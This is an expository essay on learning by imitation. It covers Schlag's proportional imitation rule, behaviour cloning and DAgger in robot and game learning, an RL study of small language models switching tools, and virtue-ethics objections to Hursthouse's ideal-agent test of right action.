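Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that this outcome is general for identical firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. If firms copy the most profitable firm and only very rarely try something else, the market spends nearly all its time at the Walrasian, or competitive, outcome, where price equals marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). This benefits customers but not the firms that copied. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*,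 extended the result to other games, including contests in which people spend money to win a prize and the use of a shared resource. Fishing from a common stock has the same structure, because the boat that catches most earns most while all the boats together deplete the fish.

The result depends on the firms being alike. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, proved that it fails with the slightest difference in costs. In the long run, the market then spends some of its time at every outcome in which all firms make the same choice. Suppose the two firms both produce 40, but one has a unit cost of only 8. It earns 480 and its rival earns 400. If the lower-cost firm cuts its output to 39, it earns 507 and its rival earns 440, so it is still ahead and its rival copies the cut. If it instead raises its output to 41, it also stays ahead,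 and its rival copies the increase. Output can therefore drift in either direction. The rival is imitating a firm whose success comes partly from lower costs, which the rival cannot copy.

Apesteguia and colleagues then ran experiments with people to test this. Contrary to their theory, the competitive outcome still predicted market outcomes well. In an earlier experiment by Malawski, which the economist Karl Schlag discusses, more than 30% of the participants switched to actions other than the one they had just observed, so simple imitation cannot fully describe how people behave in such settings. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that participants were attracted to imitation at first but later learned to behave differently. They note that imitators use more of the available information than people who learn only from their own profits, but don't necessarily use it better.

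### Copying in proportion to the difference

Schlag offers a remedy for luck that needs very little information. In Schlag (1996), *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, each person repeatedly chooses among the same options, sees the choice and payoff of one other person after each round, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. All payoffs lie between a known minimum and maximum. Under his *proportional imitation rule*, a person never copies someone who did worse. If the other person did better, she copies with this probability:

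(other person's payoff − own payoff) / (maximum − minimum)

In the example of the safe and risky options, payoffs range from 0 to 10. A safe user who meets a winner copies her with probability (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. Only one risky user in five is a winner, so a safe user who meets a risky user switches with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A risky user who meets a safe user has won nothing with probability 0.8 and then switches with probability 0.6, so she switches with probability 0.48 overall. The net movement towards the safe option is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40, which equals the difference in average payoff, 4, divided by the range, 10.

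The simpler rule of always copying someone who did better can move people towards the worse option. Suppose the risky option pays 10 with probability 0.55 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5.5, while the safe option always pays 6. The risky option pays more than the safe one over half the time, so under the simpler rule more people will switch to it than away from it. Under the proportional rule, a safe user who meets a risky user switches with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, and a risky user who meets a safe user switches with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, so the net movement is towards the safe option.

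Schlag proves that if everyone uses the proportional rule, the population's expected average payoff never falls from one round to the next, whatever the options are and however many people use each one. No other rule with this guarantee gives a larger expected improvement. People see only actual payoffs, while the guarantee concerns average ones, but lucky and unlucky results average out correctly when the difference in switching probabilities is proportional to the difference in payoffs. The guarantee applies to the population, so an individual can still lose by following the rule, as someone using the safe option does if she copies a lucky winner.

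The rule turns out to be a slower relative of success conditioning. Rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and let π(a) be the share of people using option a, q(a) its average payoff and v the average over everyone. In a large population with random meetings, the proportional rule gives approximately:

new π(a) = π(a) + π(a) × (q(a) − v)

Success conditioning with graded success changes each share in the same direction as proportional imitation but divides the change by v. If half the population starts with the safe option and half with the original risky one, the safe share rises to 60% after one round of proportional imitation and 75% after one round of success conditioning. Under proportional imitation, it passes 90% after five rounds and 99% after ten. Neither method can introduce an option that nobody is using.

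Schlag also describes a rule that requires no information about anyone else's success. A person copies whoever she meets with a probability that depends only on how far her own payoff falls short of the maximum. In the example, a safe user who meets a risky user switches with probability 0.4, and a risky user who meets a safe user switches with probability 0.8. The net movement is again 0.40 towards the safe option. Because dissatisfied people switch more often, the population's expected improvement is the same as under the proportional rule, but people move back and forth more.

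Schlag's guarantee requires that any two people are equally likely to observe each other. Seeking out the best performer breaks this condition, because far more people observe the best performer than the best performer observes. Suppose all 20 safe users observe the top earner among the 20 risky users. They will almost certainly see a payoff of 10, and each will then switch with probability 0.4. A safe user's expected payoff in the next round falls from 6 to about 4.4.

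If a person can observe two others, no rule is best in every case, but in *Which one should I imitate?* Schlag finds a variant of the proportional rule that does better than observing only one. The rule also doesn't stop the two firms' profits from falling, although it slows the fall. A firm producing 30 that sees its rival earn more by producing 35 will still copy it some of the time, and both firms' profits will then drop.

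### When the same action suits one agent and not another

The guarantee also assumes that an option has the same payoff distribution for everyone who chooses it, which is false on the mountain pass. With the values used earlier, the guides who arrived by pressing on got 10 each, while the other 54 walkers who pressed on averaged 3.6, less than half the value of turning back. A visitor might turn back in one storm, reach the hut for a payoff of 8, and then meet a guide who had arrived by pressing on. Under the proportional rule, she would press on in the next storm with probability (10 − 8)/10, or one in five. Watching the guides for many years would give her a more reliable record of their payoffs, but that record would be no more relevant to her own choice.

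Copying can still work when agents differ, as long as the same option is best for both. A strong walker is faster than a weak one in the valley and on the pass, but the weak walker can safely copy the strong walker's choice if the valley is better for both of them. The guide's knowledge of the path, by contrast, changes which option is best. A copier therefore needs to ask what made the other person successful and whether that cause would also have changed the choice.

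Differences between agents can make copying more valuable. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment in which 1,155 people tried to earn as many points as possible in ten moves through a network. Each move was worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because only that route led to the moves worth 400. People tend to avoid early losses, so they typically failed to find this strategy. Machines found it, and people could then easily learn it and pass it on. The machines searched differently from people but earned the same points for the same moves, so the best strategy for a machine was also the best for a person. People who watched only other people would rarely have seen that early losses could lead to larger gains.

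Successful people may also be at a later stage than their imitators. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) compared world-class performers in fields such as science, sport and music with peers just below that level. In their early years, the world-class performers had practised more disciplines and progressed more gradually. A young player who copies the most advanced players of her own age may therefore be copying people who will finish just below the top. But the study compared two groups of very successful people, so it cannot show how many others practised just as widely and reached neither level.

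Learners differ too, and the same method of choosing whom to copy may not suit all of them. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* models learners who can copy someone at random, follow the majority or copy the fittest, and finds that limits on what the learners can represent shift the balance between these methods.

People may learn from experience whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* notes that researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others, including "copy successful others", and argues that ordinary learning from rewards can explain key parts of this collection. On this account, someone who does well after copying successful people will copy them more often, and someone who does badly will look for a different cue for choosing whom to copy. This could correct for differences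 between agents that no one has identified in advance. But the learner has to try repeatedly and survive to see the results, and a visitor caught in her first storm has had no chance to find out whether copying guides works for her.

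## What a record of expert behaviour leaves out

Copying an expert can fail even when the expert has the same abilities as the learner and doesn't depend on luck. A record of the expert's behaviour contains only the situations the expert faced. A learner who makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the expert never faced, where she has nothing to copy. She is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes her further from the situations in the record.

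Engineers who train machines from demonstrations have known about this problem for decades. Their simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, in which a program learns to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation and then takes the action it predicts.

### A driver who never swerves

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network trained for about five minutes on camera images paired with a human driver's steering. Pomerleau saw that a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the training data would contain no examples of getting back there. The network would need such examples because it would sometimes stray when it drove by itself.

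He solved this by altering the camera images instead of asking the driver to swerve. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, which showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each altered image, the software calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. After training on these images, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

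The driver avoided being off-centre, so the record contained no examples of it. The network learned about it from Pomerleau's knowledge of geometry. This remedy requires someone who already understands the situation well enough to calculate the right action.

Pomerleau trained one network to steer a van on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. He had not planned for this situation. The network had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch, which worked as well as steering by the road while the ditch was on the right.

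### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can accumulate. Suppose a task has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction e of the steps in the expert's own attempts. The learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as e × T². If each mistake added a penalty of 1 and had no later effects, the excess would be only e × T.

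The table gives the extra cost when e is 0.01, the expert's own cost is zero and a learner who has made a mistake never recovers:

| Steps | Mistakes without later effects | Equal chance of a first mistake at each step | Worst case, e × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

In the worst case, all the disagreement is at the first step. With ten steps, a learner who goes wrong at the first step one time in ten, and would agree with the expert everywhere else, has an average error of 1%. When she goes wrong, she loses all ten steps, so her average loss is one step. With a hundred steps, she can go wrong at the first step every time, and lose all hundred, with the same average error of 1%. The extra loss can never exceed T, the number of steps, so at this error rate the formula gives no useful limit for tasks of a hundred steps or more.

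A program can match 99% of an expert's recorded actions and still fail at every attempt. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee a robot's success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets in use.

### Asking the expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In its simplest form, it works as follows:

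1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns from the record.
2. The program performs the task and gets into whatever situations its own mistakes lead to.
3. The expert states what she would do in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to the record, learns again from all of it, and returns to step 2.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" describes tests on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A program that learned only from a human player's laps did not improve as it received more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, a method in which the human also supplies the correct steering for situations the program reaches while driving, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

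They also trained a program to play *Super Mario Bros.* The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the program that learned only from the expert's games had never seen a jump from right next to one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger recorded what the expert would do in those positions, and the program learned to get free. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing such errors.

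DAgger limits the extra cost to about u × T × e, plus a constant. The error rate e is that of the best policy available to the program, measured over the situations that arise in training, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always correct a mistake at a cost of 3, then with e = 0.01 and T = 100 the limit is 3 plus the constant, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than behaviour cloning's. The guarantee is therefore useful for avoided situations that the expert could recover from, and much less useful for those that it could not.

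A record of an expert's behaviour doesn't show what she would do in situations she has never encountered. A driver who has never left her lane can still say which way to turn the wheel if the car drifts, because she is disposed to steer back. More video of her staying in her lane would not reveal that disposition. To discover it, someone would have to put her in that situation or ask her about it.

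The expert's answer may still be wrong. The expert in the *Mario* experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It could simulate the results of its actions exactly, so it could work out what to do when it was beside an obstacle, even though it never let itself get there. A human expert who has always avoided a situation may be unable to do this, and her advice is then only as good as her understanding of the situation. The same applies to new situations. A valley walker can say what she would do at the missing bridge, but she has never tested whether it works.

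### When the record is enough

Ross and Bagnell take the learner's error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask how many recorded attempts a learner needs to keep the extra cost below a chosen level. Earlier analysis suggested that this number grows with the square of the number of steps. They prove that it need only grow in proportion to the number of steps, under these conditions:

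- The learner trains with *log loss*, a penalty that rises as the learner gives less probability to the action the expert took.
- The expert's policy is among those the learner can represent.
- The learner's policy shares parameters across steps, so that what it learns at one step also applies at others.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

If R is the largest possible difference in total reward between two attempts, n is the number of recorded attempts and M is the number of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the extra cost is no more than:

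8 × R × ln(2M/δ) / n

With a thousand candidate policies, a hundred steps with a reward of up to 1 each, and 10,000 recorded attempts, the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 0.85, with 95% confidence. When the reward for a whole attempt is at most 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails, this limit doesn't depend on the number of steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer tasks.

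The proof counts whole attempts instead of single steps. The learner and the expert are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that the learner departs from the expert's choices during its own attempt equals the chance that the expert, during hers, does something the learner would not have done. The expert's record gives evidence about the second chance, and so about the first. On average, the learner does worse than the expert by at most this chance multiplied by R.

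This calculation assumes the worst about what happens after the learner disagrees with the expert. The learner does well because it rarely leaves the expert's path, and it may still be unable to recover when it does. So the result gives a good reason to trust that a large record will keep the learner out of situations the expert avoided, but no reason to trust that the learner could get out of one. The result doesn't apply to novel situations, because it assumes that the learner faces the same task under the same conditions as the expert.

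Foster and colleagues accept that error again grows with the square of the number of steps if the policy can be entirely different at each step, though asking the expert can help in that case. Error can also grow this way if the expert's choices are partly random, and then even a learner who can ask the expert may not be able to prevent it.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning got much worse as simulated movement tasks became longer, and DAgger less so. It suggests this may be mainly because the learners could not represent the expert's policy, which would break the second condition. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, even in systems that seem easy to control. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning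 Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a learner can reduce this growth by predicting the expert's actions from earlier situations instead of only the current one.

An expert who occasionally slips creates another difficulty. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a learner who wants to do as well as the expert would without the slips. If the expert takes a stray action 5% of the time, only 0.6% of her hundred-step attempts contain no slip. The others may have left the best path at some point, so the record contains little information about the later parts of that path. Leaving constants aside, the slips multiply the number of recorded attempts needed by about 190 for a hundred steps and by over 30,000 for two hundred. If the learner instead asks the same expert about the situations it reaches itself, and knows how often and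 in what way she slips, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of the number of steps. On school mathematics problems, language models that learned by asking did much better than those trained by behaviour cloning when the expert made many errors.

### Stopping when the world has changed

The missing bridge is harder than any of these cases because the expert's record was made before the environment changed. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that if the expert would face entirely different situations in the new environment, even unlimited records from the old one cannot determine what she would do. They suggest giving the learner the option to stop.

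The learner has a full record of the expert's behaviour in the old environment. In the new one, it sees where she goes but not which actions she takes, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the driver's steering commands. Many policies may fit the old record equally well, so the learner follows one, checks it against a small set of the others, and stops at the first situation where any of them would act differently. For example, records of people walking over a bridge fit both a policy of wading across when the bridge is missing and a policy of turning back. A learner that compared these two policies would stop at the missing bridge.

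Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such a learner rarely stops in the old environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. They don't count what happens after it stops. This is reasonable for their example of a self-driving car that has only driven on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. The result is less useful to the visitor on the mountain pass, who cannot safely stand still in a storm.

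### When a familiar tool stops working

An agent that cannot stop or ask has to try something the record rarely shows. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this with text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. If the lock has changed, only the hammer works. A failed key gives the same message in both cases, so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed lock.

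If a share c of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is:

c / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2^k)

With c = 0.05, an ideal believer's probability starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the hammer is the better choice once this probability passes 44%, so she should try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

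The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched tools with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 56% of the time after two failures. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. The models' choices became more consistent. They chose the hammer 77% of the time after two failures, up from 56%, and 10% of the time after one, down from 22%.

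In other training sets, most games came from a player who kept trying the key until it had failed four times. That player could still win because the recorded games allowed plenty of moves, but the tighter move limits during reinforcement learning made switching that late useless. Most models learned to switch in time when the training games used the hammer in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, but none did in 90 training runs where the rate was one in 232 or lower. In those runs, reinforcement learning reduced the models' small probability of choosing the hammer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

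The method has the model attempt each puzzle several times and compares the attempts. A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one of them switches and solves the puzzle. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted whether a run would succeed. With about 10 expected groups, one run in ten succeeded. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

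The total number of winning attempts predicted success less well, because a second win in the same group adds little. When the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, nine runs in ten learned to switch, but with groups of 256 only one in ten did. The larger groups covered 400 puzzles, of which only about 20 would have had a changed lock. More attempts also helped. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times as many attempts, close to the 15.1 that the count had predicted.

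The threshold of 35 is specific to these small models and puzzles. Changed locks appeared throughout the training games, so they were neither avoided nor new, but the record lacked timely responses to them. An expert's record can therefore be a poor guide even to situations it contains, if a late response was good enough for the expert but not for the learner.

The experiment also qualifies the earlier point that, under success conditioning, an action with zero probability stays at zero. That holds if the learner treats every situation separately, but these models usually learned to switch tools for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from other obstacles that when the usual tool fails,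 the other one may work, and this was also correct for the obstacle it had not practised on because all the obstacles shared that structure. Successes in other situations could likewise help someone at the missing bridge, if her problem shares their structure.

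## The ideal agent who would never be in the situation

An expert may owe her results to luck, make occasional mistakes, and have an incomplete record. Some moral philosophers avoid these problems by asking what an ideal person would do. Their ideal agent has every virtue and the practical wisdom to apply them. She is good by definition, so nobody has to identify her from a record. But someone that good would never be in many of the situations where ordinary people need guidance.

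This view belongs to virtue ethics, one of the three main approaches to how people should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* compares the three using the case of someone who needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping would do the most for people's well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent.

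The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse turned this approach into a test: an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Swanton (2001), in *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, notes that Hursthouse's first version lacked the word "characteristically". Hursthouse added it because even a good person sometimes acts out of character.

Anyone can use the test without a complete set of rules. A person who finds a wallet can ask what an honest person would do and see that she should return it. Luck won't mislead her, since whether an agent counts as ideal doesn't depend on how things turned out. Practical wisdom should also help the ideal agent in cases that no rule anticipates. The test still needs an account of what the virtues are, but McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, points out that rival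 theories need something similar. For example, a consequentialist has to say which consequences are best.

Swanton doubts that virtue alone qualifies someone as a guide to action. A kind and honest person may know nothing about medicine, which makes her a poor guide to medical ethics. Wisdom also can't supply facts that nobody knows. Wise officials might restrict genetically modified food because its dangers are uncertain, and if it turns out to be safe, they will have deprived people of cheaper and more plentiful food.

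### Right acts that no virtuous person would do

The objection Robert Johnson raised in *Virtue and Right* (2003) applies even to a virtuous agent who knew everything. He describes a habitual liar who writes down her lies to break the habit. Stichter explains that keeping such a list can make a person more aware of what she is doing, which can help her change. The liar seems to be doing the right thing, but a fully virtuous person would never do it, because she has no such habit.

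Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, set out the objection as an argument:

1. Some acts are right, in some circumstances, for a person who is not fully virtuous, although a fully virtuous person would not do them in any circumstances.
2. If Hursthouse's test is correct and an act is right for someone, then a fully virtuous person would do that act in some circumstances.
3. Therefore Hursthouse's test is not correct.

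They add two more cases. Ulysses knows that he can't resist the Sirens' song, so he has himself tied to his ship's mast. A fully virtuous person would not give in to the song, and so would not need the rope. Someone who has rashly made two conflicting promises should break the less important one, but a virtuous person would have taken care not to make both.

An ideal agent could not enter some situations without ceasing to be ideal. A walker who always takes the valley road could still be caught on the pass in a storm and be the same walker, but a fully honest person could not be in the position of a habitual liar without becoming less than fully honest. McAleer compares the test of what a virtuous person would do to a system of logic that cannot prove every logical truth. On this reading of Johnson, the test leaves out duties that people have because of their flaws. Aristotle's view of shame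 raises the same problem, since a person who has acted disgracefully ought to feel ashamed, but a virtuous person never has anything to be ashamed of.

A defender could describe the liar's situation more broadly. Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, discusses Liezl van Zyl's suggestion that the liar faces a difficult challenge. Virtuous people also face difficult challenges, and they seek help when they need it and don't give up. Kawall replies that almost any dilemma fits this description. He also imagines two prisoners, one guilty and one wrongly convicted, who each protect a newcomer from an assault. If the circumstances include how each man came to be in prison, a virtuous person could be in the innocent man's place but not in the guilty man's. If they include only the assault, she could be in either man's place. The test gives no way to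 choose between the two descriptions.

### The angry squash player

Hursthouse's test can also recommend an act that would be a mistake. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, discusses an example that Gary Watson invented and Michael Smith adapted. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racket. A calm and rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if this player walks over, she will hit her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down.

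Smith concludes that people should treat an ideal version of themselves as an adviser instead of an example. That means doing what the ideal self would want them to do, given their actual temper, rather than what it would do itself. The difference matters because a person's faults can give her reasons to act that her ideal self lacks. A fully informed person has no reason to look for information, for example, but the rest of us often do. Philosophers call the mistake of overlooking such reasons the conditional fallacy.

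García Duque (2019), in *The Concept of 'Rationality' in the Practical Sphere*, objects that the distinction between example and advice is not sharp. Sport teaches self-control, and many angry losers manage to shake hands. If the player is calm enough to think about what to do, her ideal self could advise her to be a good loser.

Whether that would be good advice depends on how likely the player is to control herself. Suppose a handshake is worth 10, leaving quietly 7 and hitting the opponent 0. If she has probability p of keeping control, walking over has an expected utility of 10p, so she should do it only if p is above 70%. For a perfectly calm player, p is 1, and the example and the advice agree. For a player who would keep control half the time, walking over is worth 5 and leaving is worth 7, so the example and the advice differ. The distinction therefore survives García Duque's objection,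 but the adviser's good character isn't enough to determine the answer, because she also has to predict how the actual player will behave and compare the consequences.

The adviser also needs to know which parts of the player's psychology to accept as given. According to Tubert, the adviser should accept what the person is capable of and any desires that don't rest on other desires, but correct desires that rest on mistakes. If someone wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a glass of petrol for one, the adviser accepts his desire for gin but not his desire to drink from that glass. Some cases require a further standard. A craving for pickles and an urge to hit someone may both arise without resting on any other desire, but the adviser should help to satisfy the craving and guard against the urge.

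In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, Kawall also makes the ideal agent a judge. He proposes that an act is right if and only if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. This deals with Swanton's worry about ignorance, since the observer knows whether the modified food is safe. But the officials still don't know, and they cannot consult the observer.

### Approving an act and recommending it

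Other replies keep the virtuous agent as an example but limit what the test is for. Hursthouse herself made an exception in 1999 for tragic dilemmas, in which every option is terrible. A virtuous agent can make the right decision there, but what she does may be too terrible to call right. Daniel Russell extends this idea by separating the assessment of acts from guidance about what to do. On his view, a right act is an excellent one that deserves unreserved praise. The liar ought to write down her lies, but doing so isn't excellent in this sense, so it isn't a counterexample. The squash player ought to leave, even though shaking hands would be excellent.

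Kawall doubts that this gives a sensible account even of excellence. Virtuous people do many trivial things in character, such as paying the correct bus fare. He compares these with the act of Henri, a petty criminal whose gang orders him to guard a kidnapped family. Henri is horrified and helps the family escape, at great risk to his life. No virtuous person would have become a trusted member of the gang, so on Russell's view paying the bus fare is right but Henri's act isn't.

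McAleer suggests separating the two judgements another way, by accepting that some acts are wrong but good. A man who cuts down from two packs a day to half a pack still shouldn't smoke at all, but his progress deserves praise. This fits the smoker better than the liar, because smoking half a pack is still part of the bad habit, while the liar's list is not a lie and seems to have nothing wrong with it.

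The larger problem for someone deciding what to do is that Russell answers only half of Johnson's objection. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, accepts that Russell can explain why the liar's act falls short of full approval, but says he also needs to explain why she ought to do it. If people ought to do what a virtuous agent would do, the original problem returns.

Russell's own suggestion is close to Tiberius's in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, which defines right action by the virtuous agent's reasons instead of her acts. A virtuous person cares about keeping her character in good order. The liar can act for the same reason, though it leads her to list her lies. McAleer objects that reasons broad enough for both people to share can justify too much. For example, in the television series *Dexter*, a police detective and her stepbrother, a serial killer who murders criminals,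 both want justice and a safer city.

Van Zyl adds that a virtuous person's reasons can mislead someone who has weaknesses the virtuous person lacks. Her example is a man deciding whether to accept a party invitation. A virtuous person might go because it would be lovely to see everyone, but this man should consider that he will probably drink too much, or lose his temper when he sees a former partner with her new lover. A virtuous person would have no grounds to make either prediction about herself.

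### Avoiding vice and hitting a target

Van Zyl therefore proposes that when people can't act excellently, they should concentrate on avoiding what a vicious person would characteristically do. McAleer argues that a similar rule supports a duty of self-improvement, because a vicious person wouldn't try to improve. Aristotle similarly advises people to pull away from their own worst tendencies.

Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that a completely vicious person is impossible, since nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same thing at once. A person with only some vices will often do the right thing while acting in character. A practised liar might well write down her lies to keep her stories consistent, and if that is characteristic of liars, the rule forbids the reforming liar from writing down hers. The rule also gives too little guidance. It forbids the squash player from hitting her opponent,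 but it doesn't imply that she should avoid shaking hands.

Hursthouse also offers rules drawn from single virtues and vices, such as "Do what is honest" and "Don't do what is cruel". These are useful in ordinary life, and a person can follow them without being fully virtuous. Nieswandt and Hlobil object that they are circular as an answer to Johnson. On Aristotle's view, the brave or honest act in a situation is the one a practically wise person would choose, and Johnson's point is that such a person couldn't be in the situation. The rules also leave unclear which virtue should guide Ulysses. He is incapable of temperance, so perhaps he should be prudent, but he can't tell from the rules when to switch from temperance to prudence.

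Swanton defines right action without referring to an ideal agent. Each virtue has a target. Benevolence, for example, aims at the good of other people. An act that hits a virtue's target is virtuous in that respect, and an act is right if it is virtuous overall. A person can hit a target without having the virtue. On this account, Ulysses acts well by hitting the target of prudence. Nieswandt and Hlobil object that Swanton doesn't explain which virtues matter in which circumstances or how to combine them. She does try to say when an act is virtuous overall, so the dispute is partly about whether her account is detailed enough.

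Luck matters again on Swanton's account, because a wise person's act can miss its target through no fault of her own. Swanton also says her criterion is not a method for deciding what to do. Her proposal may give the correct verdict on the liar, but without predicting what a virtuous agent would do. Curzer (2023) would drop ideal agents from virtue ethics, and argues that using ideals as goals is unhelpful and even harmful.

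### Two meanings of "would do"

Nieswandt and Hlobil want to keep the ideal agent. They argue that Johnson's objection depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "what a fully virtuous agent would do in C", where C is the situation. The phrase can mean either of these:

- *Virtuous in the situation*: what someone would do if she were in C and were fully virtuous there.
- *Virtuous beforehand*: what someone who is actually fully virtuous would do if she came to be in C, where she might no longer be fully virtuous.

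Write F for "she is fully virtuous", C for "she is in the situation" and A for "she does the act". Let the arrow □→ stand for "if this were so, that would be so", and → for a plain "if ... then". The two meanings are then:

(F and C) □→ A

F → (C □→ A)

In the first formula, her virtue is part of what we imagine about the situation. In the second, it describes the actual person, and we imagine only that she gets into the situation. The difference changes the answer in all the cases so far, if the squash player's uncontrollable anger counts as part of her situation:

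| Situation | Virtuous in the situation | Virtuous beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Being a habitual liar | No answer | Writes down her lies |
| Being unable to resist the Sirens | No answer | Has himself tied to the mast |
| Having rashly made conflicting promises | No answer | Breaks the less important one |
| Being too angry to shake hands safely | No answer | Leaves the court |

Premise 1 of Johnson's argument is true of people who are fully virtuous in the situation, since none of them is trying to cure herself of lying. Premise 2 is true of people who are virtuous beforehand. If the test is correct in that sense, a person who is fully virtuous now would write down her lies if she became a liar, but she need not still be fully virtuous when she does it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about people who are virtuous at different times.

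Johnson could make premise 1 about people who are virtuous beforehand as well. He would then have to claim that a virtuous person who lost her honesty would not take steps to recover it, but his examples don't support that.

The reply works only if a fully virtuous person has dispositions that she never shows while she remains fully virtuous, much as a strategy in a game covers points that the players never reach. Nieswandt and Hlobil argue that such dispositions can be necessary for virtue even if a person could live a perfect life without using them. They compare them to the immune system. A flourishing human being is disposed to produce antibodies if she catches an infectious disease, but once she catches one she is no longer fully flourishing. The example is imperfect because healthy people also produce antibodies after a vaccination or an infection that they never notice. Their other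 example is clearer. An ideal car has a spare tyre even if it never has a puncture.

They give three arguments that virtue includes such dispositions:

- A character without them would improve if it acquired them, so it isn't yet perfect.
- A virtuous person must be able to fail. Socrates refused to escape from prison before his execution, and he deserves less credit if he couldn't have been tempted.
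- A person who couldn't fail would be a poor model for those who can. Imitating her would be like drawing confidence from a tightrope walker in a safety harness before crossing without one.

The argument about improvement is the strongest. A character that would repair itself seems better than one that would not, even if Cicero was right that virtue cannot be lost. Nieswandt and Hlobil doubt that he was, and cite Boethius, who wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in prison partly to regain his hope. Their example of Socrates supports less than they need, because it shows how he dealt with temptation while he was still virtuous, not what he would have done after giving in.

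### Where the answer has to come from

Interpreting the test this way allows for a right answer in the liar's case but doesn't identify it. A complete record of an honest woman's life would not show whether she would keep a list, confess to her friends or see a therapist if she became a liar, just as a walker's safe arrival by the valley road doesn't show what she would do in a storm. Engineers can ask a living expert about situations she has avoided, but we can't ask the honest woman because she is imaginary.

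Nieswandt and Hlobil base their account of right action on an account of good reasoning. A practical inference is reasoning that ends in an action, such as deciding to help someone because she needs help and helping would be easy. On their account, an act is right for a person in a situation if and only if it could result from a good practical inference from the attitudes she has in that situation. An inference is good if a society can flourish only when its people are disposed to make it. They then assume that everyone in a flourishing society is fully virtuous. It follows that an act is right exactly when someone who was already virtuous would do it.

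On Nieswandt and Hlobil's account, the requirements of a flourishing society determine which inferences are good, and the good inferences determine what the virtuous person is disposed to do. Someone who wants to predict her behaviour in a situation she never encounters must therefore already know which reasoning is good there, and the prediction adds nothing to that knowledge. Nieswandt and Hlobil would not regard this as a failure, since they say their account explains what makes acts right, not how people find out. They leave open exactly what flourishing is, and they think a person should help because someone needs help, not because a virtuous person would.

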